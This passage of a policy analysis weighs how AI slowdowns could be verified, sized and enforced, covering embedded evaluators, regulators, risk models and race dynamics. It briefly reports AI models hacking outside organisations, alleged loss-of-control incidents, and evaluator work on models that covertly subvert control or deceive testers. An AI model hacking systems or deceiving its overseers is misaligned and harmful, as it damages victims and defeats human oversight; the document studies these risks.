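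The industry replies to Karpf that only the companies hold the data. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see training runs, internal use or computing records. According to KTVU, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

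This is a good argument for giving outsiders access, but not for letting companies judge themselves. Banks hold their own data too, and supervisors can compel them to hand it over. Leaving disclosure to the companies can also delay it. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

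Amodei moved some way towards Karpf's position. In his second essay, he warns against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution" and asks for a law.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators are the proposed answer to both problems, since they could use a company's data without working for the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that tests of the model alone don't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of the model.

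In his September essay, Amodei also called evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pace development. Altman promised evaluators the same kind of employee-like access at OpenAI. Since October, the two companies have granted the following access.

| Assessor | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | six staff with office space and internal access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
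| SecureBio | Anthropic | the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | evaluations and adversarial testing | early stage, with more limited access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | whether models covertly subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | six staff for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
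| METR | OpenAI | misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run so far | sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | on site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | monitoring and debugging of training runs | works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

METR has the widest access of any assessor at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's staff can use roughly the same systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. The terms took some negotiation because both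 Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Both companies also choose their own reviewers.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. That right at least allows readers to tell a clean result from an incomplete investigation.

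Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who finds the scopes very narrow. She says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an engineer who wants to report that a pause never happened would have good reason to stay silent. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods,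 which bear on Karpf's worry about evaluators who become employees.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but doesn't think the programme fulfils Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. In his post on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz writes that neither company has granted full employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. He also asks who decides what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough, and thinks embedded evaluators are only part of the answer.

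OpenAI's four assessors will study alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None is assigned to check training schedules or how the company divides its chips, which is a more basic gap for a policy on pace. They might discover that a model deceives its testers and still be unable to say whether OpenAI paused training for two weeks. To confirm a slowdown, an evaluator needs dated plans, computing records from before and after the change, and permission to publish at least whether the plans and records agree. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to this, and its study of the company's acceleration shows that it can examine speed as well as safety.

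### When the state is the judge

Karpf would give the job to government. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Unlike an invited evaluator, a state can compel evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit comes after the harm, however, so it can punish a company for going too fast but can't set the limit in advance.

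Companies can also capture a regulator. Karpf's argument about pay applies at least as strongly to government inspectors, who usually earn less than staff at AI companies and may hope to work for one later. A captured agency may even enforce strict rules if they keep competitors out. Tech Trenches suspects that Amodei's law would work this way, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford tests, an embedded evaluator and a waiting period, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier cannot. If compliance costs $70 million a year, a company with $35 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $350 million would spend 20%. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most small companies but still cover a challenger that has almost caught up.

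Officials could abuse the power too, as they could with risk assessments. An agency that can block training might treat a company leniently because it wants that company's models for itself. The technology analyst Ben Thompson dismissed Amodei's September proposal as mostly about political control of AI. Mowshowitz accepts that any way of pacing AI gives some people power over its course, and that this is worrying, but he thinks it would be worse to have nobody in charge while AI systems outperform people at nearly everything.

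Hammond proposes something between self-regulation and regulation by an agency. Companies would form a consortium under the Defense Production Act, an American law that can shield approved agreements between competitors from antitrust claims. The consortium would fund an independent organisation to test models, monitor their internal use and enforce coordinated delays. This would spread the power more widely, but the companies would still fund the organisation that judges them.

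Courts offer another check. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, under which only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt and a federal judge would decide. According to Tech Trenches, the department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A judge is harder to capture than an agency, and the high threshold makes political abuse difficult. But the threshold would also make the bill almost useless for enforcing a speed limit, because nobody could prove that a company created an imminent risk that large by training its next model two months too early.

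## Working out how large a slowdown must be

After choosing a variable, a baseline and a judge, a drafter still has to specify a number for how large the slowdown must be. A slowdown can make a catastrophe less likely even if it is too small to measure, and it can achieve nothing even if everyone notices it.

### How small a delay can anyone see?

We can estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks by assuming, generously, that it held back the whole frontier by exactly six weeks. At 15 ECI points a year, between Epoch AI's trend of 14 and the recent rate of about 16, six weeks of progress is 15 × 6/52 = 1.7 points. If the time horizon doubles every four months, then in six weeks (1.38 months) it grows by a factor of 2^(1.38/4), or 1.27. The same calculation works for longer delays.

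| Delay | ECI points | Factor in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| six weeks | 1.7 | 1.27 |
| six months | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| a year | 15 | 8 |

Neither measure is precise enough to confirm a six-week delay. Re-estimation alone can move an ECI score by up to a point, and the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost five points wide. METR's confidence interval for one model's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, and the frontier takes almost 11 months to advance that far if the horizon doubles every four months. Only the one-year delay in the table changes the horizon by more than that.

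Measuring a slowdown from test scores also requires knowing how fast the scores would have risen without it. METR's interval for the recent speedup at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. Applied to 14 points a year, that gives 21 to 39 points a year. If the frontier gains 18 points in a year under some policy, the policy has delayed progress by about seven weeks if the low figure is right, or six and a half months if the high one is. An agency that orders a short delay therefore can't confirm it from test scores.

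Delaying a training run may also delay the frontier by much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continued while pretraining was delayed. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Three days correspond to about 0.1 ECI points.

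Anthropic's 14-day waiting period sounds smaller but has a larger effect, because it applies to each new model that advances the frontier. If the company kept to it throughout takeoff, the modeled delay is about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research and about four weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. For Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days, the delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. That assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All of these delays are medians of wide distributions.

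### Risks of waiting and risks of advancing

How much a delay lowers the risk depends on where the risk comes from. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in some condition, so the total risk grows with time. If nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of breaking out each year, the chance over a century is 39%. A step risk comes from a transition, such as switching on a new kind of machine, and ends when the transition is over. Its size depends on how well people have prepared, so taking longer over the step doesn't help unless they use the time to prepare.

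The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both state risk and step risk in a model of takeoff. Operating an AI system of a given capability adds risk every month (state risk), and each advance in capability adds more, however long the advance takes (step risk). Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so the total state risk grows and the step risk stays the same. During a complete pause there is no step risk, but existing systems continue to add state risk. In Gan's model, slowing down makes people safer only through the safety research they do in the meantime.

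Economists add up such risks using the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. Monthly hazards sum to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In an invented example, a takeoff has a state hazard of 0.01 per month and step hazards that total 0.60.

| Takeoff | State hazard | Step hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
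| 18 months | 0.18 | 0.60 | 54% |
| 30 months, no better prepared | 0.30 | 0.60 | 59% |
| 30 months, step hazard halved | 0.30 | 0.30 | 45% |

The extra year adds 0.12 of state hazard, so it lowers the total hazard only if safety research cuts the step hazard by more than a fifth. If a company instead spends the year selling access to its existing models, the total hazard rises slightly.

### The case that slower can be more dangerous

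In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue formally that faster technological progress can lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. An existential catastrophe here is one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. They consider technology as a whole, with AI as one example.

In the simplest version of the model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out in slides from January 2025, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard over the entire future is

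X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and civilisation survives with probability e^(−X). The integral runs over levels of technology and divides the hazard at each level by the speed at which society passes through it. Faster progress means less time at every level, so X falls, provided it was finite to begin with. If technology stops for good at a level with any hazard at all, X grows without limit and catastrophe is only a matter of time.

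For example, a society might face a hazard of 0.2% a year for 50 years and 1% a year for the next 50, after which it is safe. X is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of catastrophe is 45%. If the society moves through both stages twice as fast, X is 0.3 and the chance is 26%. But the worse stage begins 25 years earlier, so people alive now face more risk. Goff (2025) points out that an acceleration may raise the risk in the short term and still lower it in the long term.

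The argument gets stronger if governments respond sensibly. A rich society gains less from extra consumption than a poor one and has more to lose, so it should give up a larger share of its income for safety. Risk then rises with wealth at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the idea, from an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, that every year carries some risk, so a society that gets rich sooner, and can then turn to safety, lives through fewer risky years.

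Much depends on the assumption that safety keeps up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves with time instead. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, and the hazard is technology multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), a factor that shrinks at the same rate however fast technology grows. If k is 0.5, X is 2 and civilisation survives with a probability of 14%. If k is 1.5, X is infinite and civilisation doesn't survive. Laws, treaties and the training of human researchers mostly advance with time, while safety research by AI systems advances with technology. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is over which of these will contribute more to safety.

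Step risks, which the two economists call transition risks, also weaken the result. The hazard from these risks is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves its duration, so the total hazard doesn't change. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard and halves its duration, so the total doubles. This might happen if running several dangerous experiments at once is worse than running them one after another. Faster growth could still help indirectly, by giving people more reason to pay for safety.

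When both kinds of risk are present and ζ is above 1, there is a safest speed. According to the newest version of 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this speed is finite, and it is above zero as long as any state risk remains. Suppose the frontier has to gain 100 points of capability to reach safety, and the yearly hazard is 0.01 + 0.0001 × g², where g is the speed in points per year.

| Speed (points a year) | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
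|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5 years | 35% |
| 20 | 5 years | 22% |
| 10 | 10 years | 18% |
| 5 | 20 years | 22% |

With these numbers, slowing from 40 points a year to 10 nearly halves the risk, but slowing further to 5 reverses part of that reduction. According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

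Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue that faster AI may be safer. This goes further than the paper supports, because the theorem in its 2024 abstract is about accelerating all sectors equally, whereas a limit on frontier AI leaves other sectors, such as vaccines and computer security, moving at their old speed. *Book Review*, a post about the paper, also objects that its reasoning suits static risks better than transition risks, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as a transition risk.

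The model is a much better argument against stopping forever than against stopping for a while. If all other existential risks together come to 0.2% a year, and advanced AI would remove them, a two-year delay adds about 0.4 percentage points of existential risk, while a 200-year delay adds about 33. Two years of useful safety work could easily reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.4 points.

### Three shapes of benefit

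The benefit of a delay can grow with its length in different ways. Each week may lower the risk by the same amount. There may be no benefit until some essential piece of work is finished. Or each week may help less than the one before, because people do the most useful work first.

In this example, a safety task, such as building a monitor that reliably catches sabotage, takes nine months. Without a delay, dangerous AI would arrive on the day work begins, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. In all three versions, a nine-month delay lowers the risk to 10%.

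| Delay | Proportional | Nil until the task is done | Diminishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| six weeks | 18.5% | 20% | 18.0% |
| six months | 13.3% | 20% | 12.6% |
| a year | 6.7% | 10% | 7.9% |

In the last column, each nine months of delay halves the remaining risk, so someone who accepts that column should want to start with whatever delay is available. Someone who accepts the middle column should regard a six-month delay as a waste and a one-year delay as well worth it.

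In the middle column, a short delay can help more if the work is already under way. If the team started eight months before the danger arrives, a six-week delay is enough to finish the work and lower the risk to 10%. A company that defends a short delay should therefore be able to name the task it expects to complete and say how much of it remains.

Nobody knows in advance how long such a task will take, so the expected benefit of a delay rises gradually instead of jumping at a single threshold. If every length from 3 to 15 months is equally likely, the chance of finishing is zero after six weeks, 25% after six months and 75% after a year. The expected risks are then 20%, 17.5% and 12.5%. With many tasks of uncertain length, the total benefit is nearly proportional to the length of the delay, except that very short delays still achieve little.

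According to NDTV Profit, Amodei would use the time for operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. The benefit of extra time probably grows differently for each. Operations include monitoring and the sealed environments in which companies test models, where engineers can repair the worst faults within weeks and each later repair matters less. Interpretability may be closer to a threshold, because a method that explains half of what a model does might miss the half that deceives people. Passing a law is also a threshold, because a bill has no legal force until it is enacted.

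Gan's model combines two of the shapes. Gan uses it to test whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and an end to takeoff at most 12 months late. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 1.5-year takeoff with a 75% risk. The most capable model would pose about 57 times the risk that the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a company's compute, so the work would take about 17 months. Takeoff may last at most 30 months (the original 18 plus the 12-month delay), so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. If it is half as productive, the work takes 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep both promises however the chips are divided.

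For the ceiling, extra time has no value until there is enough of it, but even a short slowdown can reduce the risk itself. If Gan's halvings of the hazard all took place before takeoff and applied equally to every later danger, the first 2.9 months would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50%, and the next three periods of the same length would lower it to 29%, 16% and 8%. As Gan stresses, though, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, and all these figures depend on that.

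### Weeks, years or never

Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, without allowing for research that continued in the meantime.

Amodei objected to the proposed 2023 pause because people could learn little from models that weak, which implies that the date of a slowdown matters as well as its length. In terms of the shapes above, the curve was almost flat then, whereas he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". His argument is persuasive for experiments on models, but less so for work that needs no strong model, such as drafting laws or training auditors. A six-month pause in 2023 would have moved every later date back by six months, giving that work more time.

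Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years" of slowdown. He and his colleagues don't believe that people will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with help from AI systems. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. They differ from Amodei mostly in how long they estimate the task will take. If the task takes eight years and there is no benefit until it is finished, Amodei's two years would achieve nothing.

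Representative Casar and Senator Sanders want a ban with no end date. According to Common Dreams, their bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, so it would delay AI above one level indefinitely and AI below that level temporarily. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today.

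A permanent ban follows from the view that no amount of preparation would make the step acceptable, or that nobody could tell when it had. Amodei rejects even a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because a pause would delay AI's benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He promises to stop if he changes his mind about whether they can. Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei does not explain why he believes they can or how he would discover that he was wrong. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would show how much Amodei's objection depends on competitors and how much on the benefits of AI.

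### What a delay costs

Those benefits are the most serious reason not to make a slowdown longer than necessary. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some people would die during a delay who would otherwise have lived.

A drafter can compare the benefit and harm of a delay by counting lives. Suppose that advanced AI, once available, would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A year's delay would then lose 10 million lives, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 10 million/8 billion, or 0.125 percentage points. In the example of the nine-month task, it lowers the probability by at least 10 points, which saves at least 800 million lives in expectation, 80 times the number lost. But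 someone who puts the initial risk at 0.1%, and thinks a year would halve it, expects the delay to save only 4 million lives and should oppose it. For people who accept this way of counting, the decision depends more on the size of the risk than on the size of the benefits.

The comparison also shows that a delay can be too short. If delaying has no benefit until the task is finished, a six-month delay that ends before then causes 5 million deaths and saves nobody. A six-week delay causes over a million deaths. Short delays may have some value as practice, as Lifland says of Anthropic's waiting period, but practice doesn't require delaying all frontier AI development.

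A slowdown would do less harm than the example suggests, because biologists can keep using existing models and new drugs still need clinical trials, which a better model shortens only in part. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks most moral theories would put avoiding the risks ahead of AI's potential benefits when the risks are this high, because a slowdown only postpones the benefits. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at something like 40%, though he warns that this number changes from day to day. But postponement is no comfort to someone who is dying now, and a slowdown means that person gives up something for the safety of others.

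Customers also lose some of the value of the services they receive, which Gan measures over five years. One policy that keeps both of his promises puts all compute into safety research first, then develops AI on the original schedule while still reserving every spare chip for safety. It lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. In that case, customers lose 13% of the five-year value and everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, seven and a half months of initial safety work are enough, and the loss falls to 4.1%. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses and make it easier to work out how large a slowdown must be.

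### Catching up after a pause

A pause of one year usually delays dangerous AI by less than a year, because companies resume with more chips and better methods than they had when they stopped. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so the chips alone double the speed of research every year. (Better models speed it up further, but they help equally at each level of capability whether or not there was a pause, so they drop out of the comparison.)

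Count research in years of work at the initial speed. An uninterrupted takeoff of 18 months needs (2^1.5 − 1)/ln 2 = 2.64 such years. If the company does no capabilities research for the first 12 months and then resumes with its usual share of chips, it starts at twice the initial speed. It completes the same amount of work at time T, in years, where

2^T = 2^1.5 + 1 = 3.83

so T is 1.94 years, or 23 months. The year's pause has delayed the end of takeoff by only five months. It has also squeezed the climb itself from 18 months into 11, which is the opposite of what people who worry about a fast takeoff want.

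The rule can prevent this by also limiting capabilities research after the pause. Gan shows that a company whose compute has quadrupled can follow its original path exactly one year late, the full length of the pause, by using an eighth of its chips for capabilities research instead of half. This frees three eighths of its chips for safety work or customers.

Pauses that cover only large training runs lose even more of their effect, because companies can keep improving algorithms through smaller experiments and adding chips. At the annual growth rates used earlier for a compute freeze, 4.5-fold for compute and threefold for efficiency, the first training run after a one-year pause could have 13.5 times the effective compute of the last one before it. The company would then reach in a single jump the level it would have reached without the pause. In practice, the jump would probably be somewhat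 smaller, because some methods can be proven only in large runs and a company with less to sell may buy fewer chips. But testers would still face one very unfamiliar model instead of the three or four intermediate ones they might have studied, and the step risk could be higher than without a pause.

A long pause builds up more potential for a fast takeoff than a short one. AI Futures Project describes unused compute under an international agreement as "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Its *AI 2040* scenario therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which puts the chips at risk of destruction. The group considers this less important for a slowdown in one country, which would be shorter.

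A proposal for a pause should therefore specify how fast development may proceed afterwards, for example no more than 15 ECI points a year for the first two years. It should also measure the delay when the frontier reaches the dangerous level, not when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario with no speed limit after the pause, a drafter who needed nine extra months for a safety task before the end of takeoff, and chose a one-year pause to leave a margin, would end up four months short.

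## Accounting for competitors

A company that slows down controls only the date it reaches a capability level itself. The frontier reaches that level when the first company does, so a proposal has to distinguish delaying one company from delaying the frontier.

### When the leader waits

Suppose Company A is 12 weeks ahead of Company B, and B's plans don't depend on A's. If A delays its work by six weeks, it still reaches every later level first, so the frontier moves back six weeks and A's lead shrinks to six weeks. If A's lead is only four weeks, the same delay moves the frontier back only four weeks, because B reaches each level four weeks after A would have. The last two weeks of the delay slow only A, which ends up two weeks behind B.

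A company that leads by L and waits for D delays the frontier by whichever is smaller. The same rule applies to a group of companies that wait together, where L is the lead of the group's best company over the best one outside it. Suppose B is four weeks behind A, and C is ten weeks behind A. If A and B both wait six weeks, they delay the frontier by six weeks, but A alone could have delayed it by only four.

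A delay shortens a company's lead only by as much as it sets back the company's capabilities. WPXI reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But if Lifland is right that starting pretraining late postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, Anthropic lost only days of its lead. Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

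### Followers who copy the leader

AI developers that trail the leader learn a great deal from it. They distil its released models, hire its staff, read its papers and sometimes steal its methods. Economists call such benefits spillovers. When the leader slows down, its followers eventually have less to copy and slow down too.

Let φ be the fraction of A's delay that passes on to B. If φ is one half, each week that A waits delays B by half a week. The frontier moves by the smaller of D and L + φD, and A stays first as long as D is less than L/(1 − φ). The table compares this case with the one in which B copies nothing. All figures are in weeks.

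| A's lead | A's delay | Frontier moves (no copying) | A's new position | Frontier moves (φ = 0.5) | A's new position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 | first by 6 | 6 | first by 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | second by 2 | 6 | first by 1 |
| none | 6 | none | second by 6 | 3 | second by 3 |
| 12 | 26 | 12 | second by 14 | 25 | second by 1 |

When half the delay passes on, a leader can wait twice as long before losing first place. But φ is hard to measure and is probably small for a short delay in training, because B can keep distilling the models A has already released.

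Delaying a release keeps the model from rivals who might distil it but not from the company's own researchers, so Anthropic may have widened its capability lead by withholding Mythos for four months. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei defended Anthropic's record by citing this delay and the company's decision to turn away firms under Chinese control. Turning those firms away protects Anthropic's lead as well as safety, because it also reduces copying.

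### A model of the race

Companies also respond to each other's choices. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman work out how much safety competitors would give up to win. In their model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

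In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The paper then looks for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its precautions while the others keep theirs.

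If everyone knows everyone's ability, only the two best teams matter. Let the leader's ability exceed the second team's by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its precautions to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, so its victory would be worth slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

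The leader chooses Δ/e, the safest level that meets this condition, or takes complete precautions if Δ is larger than e. When Δ is no larger than e, the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | none | 40% |

With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader puts 0.6 into precautions, twice its advantage, and still wins, because its rival would rather lose to a fairly careful team than win with a reckless AI. Between bitter enemies, the leader can put no more into precautions than its advantage.

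More teams generally mean more risk, because the top two are likely to be closer in ability. With μ and e both at 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Risk falls when ability matters more than recklessness. If μ is 3, abilities vary more widely, so leaders can take more precautions and still win, and the average risk for two teams is 30%.

The most surprising result is that the risk is lower when two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, than when they know everything. With μ and e at 1, the risk is 50% in the first case and 67% in the second. This is because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, and close races are more common in this model than runaway ones. The result is an argument against companies publishing their capability scores, as OpenAI did with perplexity. But the model covers only information about ability,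 and it doesn't allow for bargains between rivals, which reports from embedded evaluators about precautions could make possible.

Several other assumptions fail in the present case:

- The teams choose their precautions once. Real companies can watch each other and change course, and governments can bind them by law.
- The race has one finish and one winner. AI companies bring out one model after another, and a company that is a month behind can still sell its own. That makes losing less terrible and should reduce recklessness.
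- Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into outside organisations, so the danger adds up across companies.
- The teams' abilities are independent. Copying keeps followers close to the leader, but it also passes some of the leader's delay on to them.
- Every team knows how dangerous its AI is. In reality, an optimistic company can take a large gamble without believing that it is gambling.

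Some of these failures raise the risk and others lower it, so the percentages are useless as forecasts. The way risk depends on the lead and on enmity seems more robust, because it requires only that the leader wants to stay first and that precautions take time.

### How far behind is China?

If the US government slowed all of its frontier companies, the relevant lead would be the one they hold over China's best developer. AI Futures Project estimates this lead at about four to eight months in raw capability. But much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered, so the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. In the notation above, L/(1 − φ) is about 12 months, so φ is about one third if the lead is eight months and two thirds if it is four.

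Others put the lead somewhat higher. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if measured by how far China could push the frontier by itself. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap. According to Inc. Russia, Dean Ball of OpenAI responded to the open-weight release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by saying that such releases could undermine the leading AI companies' business model. His remark suggests that the gap is small enough for customers to consider switching, though customers also care about price.

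Comparisons of released models can understate an American company's lead over a Chinese one. Suppose they show a gap of six months, but the American company used its model internally for 15 weeks before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while the Chinese company released its model as soon as it was built. The gap between the models they have built is then more than nine months, although theft can shrink it to days.

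The estimate that China would take a year to catch up is less certain than the estimate of the lead. A halt would stop new American models, but Chinese companies could still distil the existing ones. Suppose the lead is six months and half of China's pace comes from copying. China would need 12 months to catch up if all copying stopped on the day of the halt, but only six if copying existing models could sustain its pace until then. American companies could lengthen this period by restricting access to their models, but they would lose some revenue.

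Once China has caught up, it has nothing left to copy and advances at half its former pace. Without a halt, the frontier would advance by 24 months of progress in two years. With a two-year American halt, it would advance by six months if copying stopped at once, and by nine months if copying continued until China drew level. A halt can therefore keep slowing the frontier long after the United States has lost first place. This supports Mowshowitz's distinction between matching the frontier and pushing it, but it wouldn't reassure a government that fears Chinese dominance.

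AI Futures Project still considers a slowdown by the United States alone worthwhile. China might follow because it too wants AI development to be safe, and the two countries could then formalise their slowdowns. If China didn't follow at first, the experience would help set up an international regime later. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again.

Keeping the option to speed up again shortens the time for which companies can safely slow down. If China needs 12 months to catch up, American officials take two months to notice that it is close, and companies take two more to restart, the slowdown can safely last only eight months. The companies would then have to rush through the capability levels where AI Futures Project most wants them to go slowly. The group expects a domestic slowdown to gain at most a year or so, compared with years or even decades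 under an international agreement.

### Can slowing down lengthen the lead?

AI Futures Project argues that slowing down can help despite competition, if companies use the time to secure their models. Companies are far from being able to keep out a state's spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately.

Suppose American companies would reach superhuman AI in 24 months at full speed, and China would steal it one month later. The companies need 28 months to secure their weights. Without theft, China would be six months behind, and any American delay would delay China by half as long.

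| American delay | US reaches superhuman AI | China reaches it | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | month 24 | month 25, by theft | 1 month |
| 4 months | month 28 | month 32 | 4 months |
| 10 months | month 34 | month 35 | 1 month |

A delay of four months makes the lead four times as long, but a delay of more than ten months leaves a shorter lead than racing would. A delay of less than four months doesn't help either, because the weights aren't yet secure. The table is optimistic in one respect, since thieves could take weaker models before month 28 and use them to speed up Chinese research. The argument also depends on the company using the delay to finish security work that it would not have finished in time at full speed. A company that slows down without improving its security loses part of its lead.

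The United States can also try to slow China directly. Amodei calls for both coordination with China and strict controls on chip exports. If such controls cut China's pace by a tenth, the American lead would grow by 1.2 months a year. That would offset only a short American delay each year, and the controls might make China less willing to coordinate.

### Acting alone

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has exempted the company from pausing when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of the lead calculation. A company without a lead can't delay the frontier by pausing, so the exemption covers the pauses that would delay it least.

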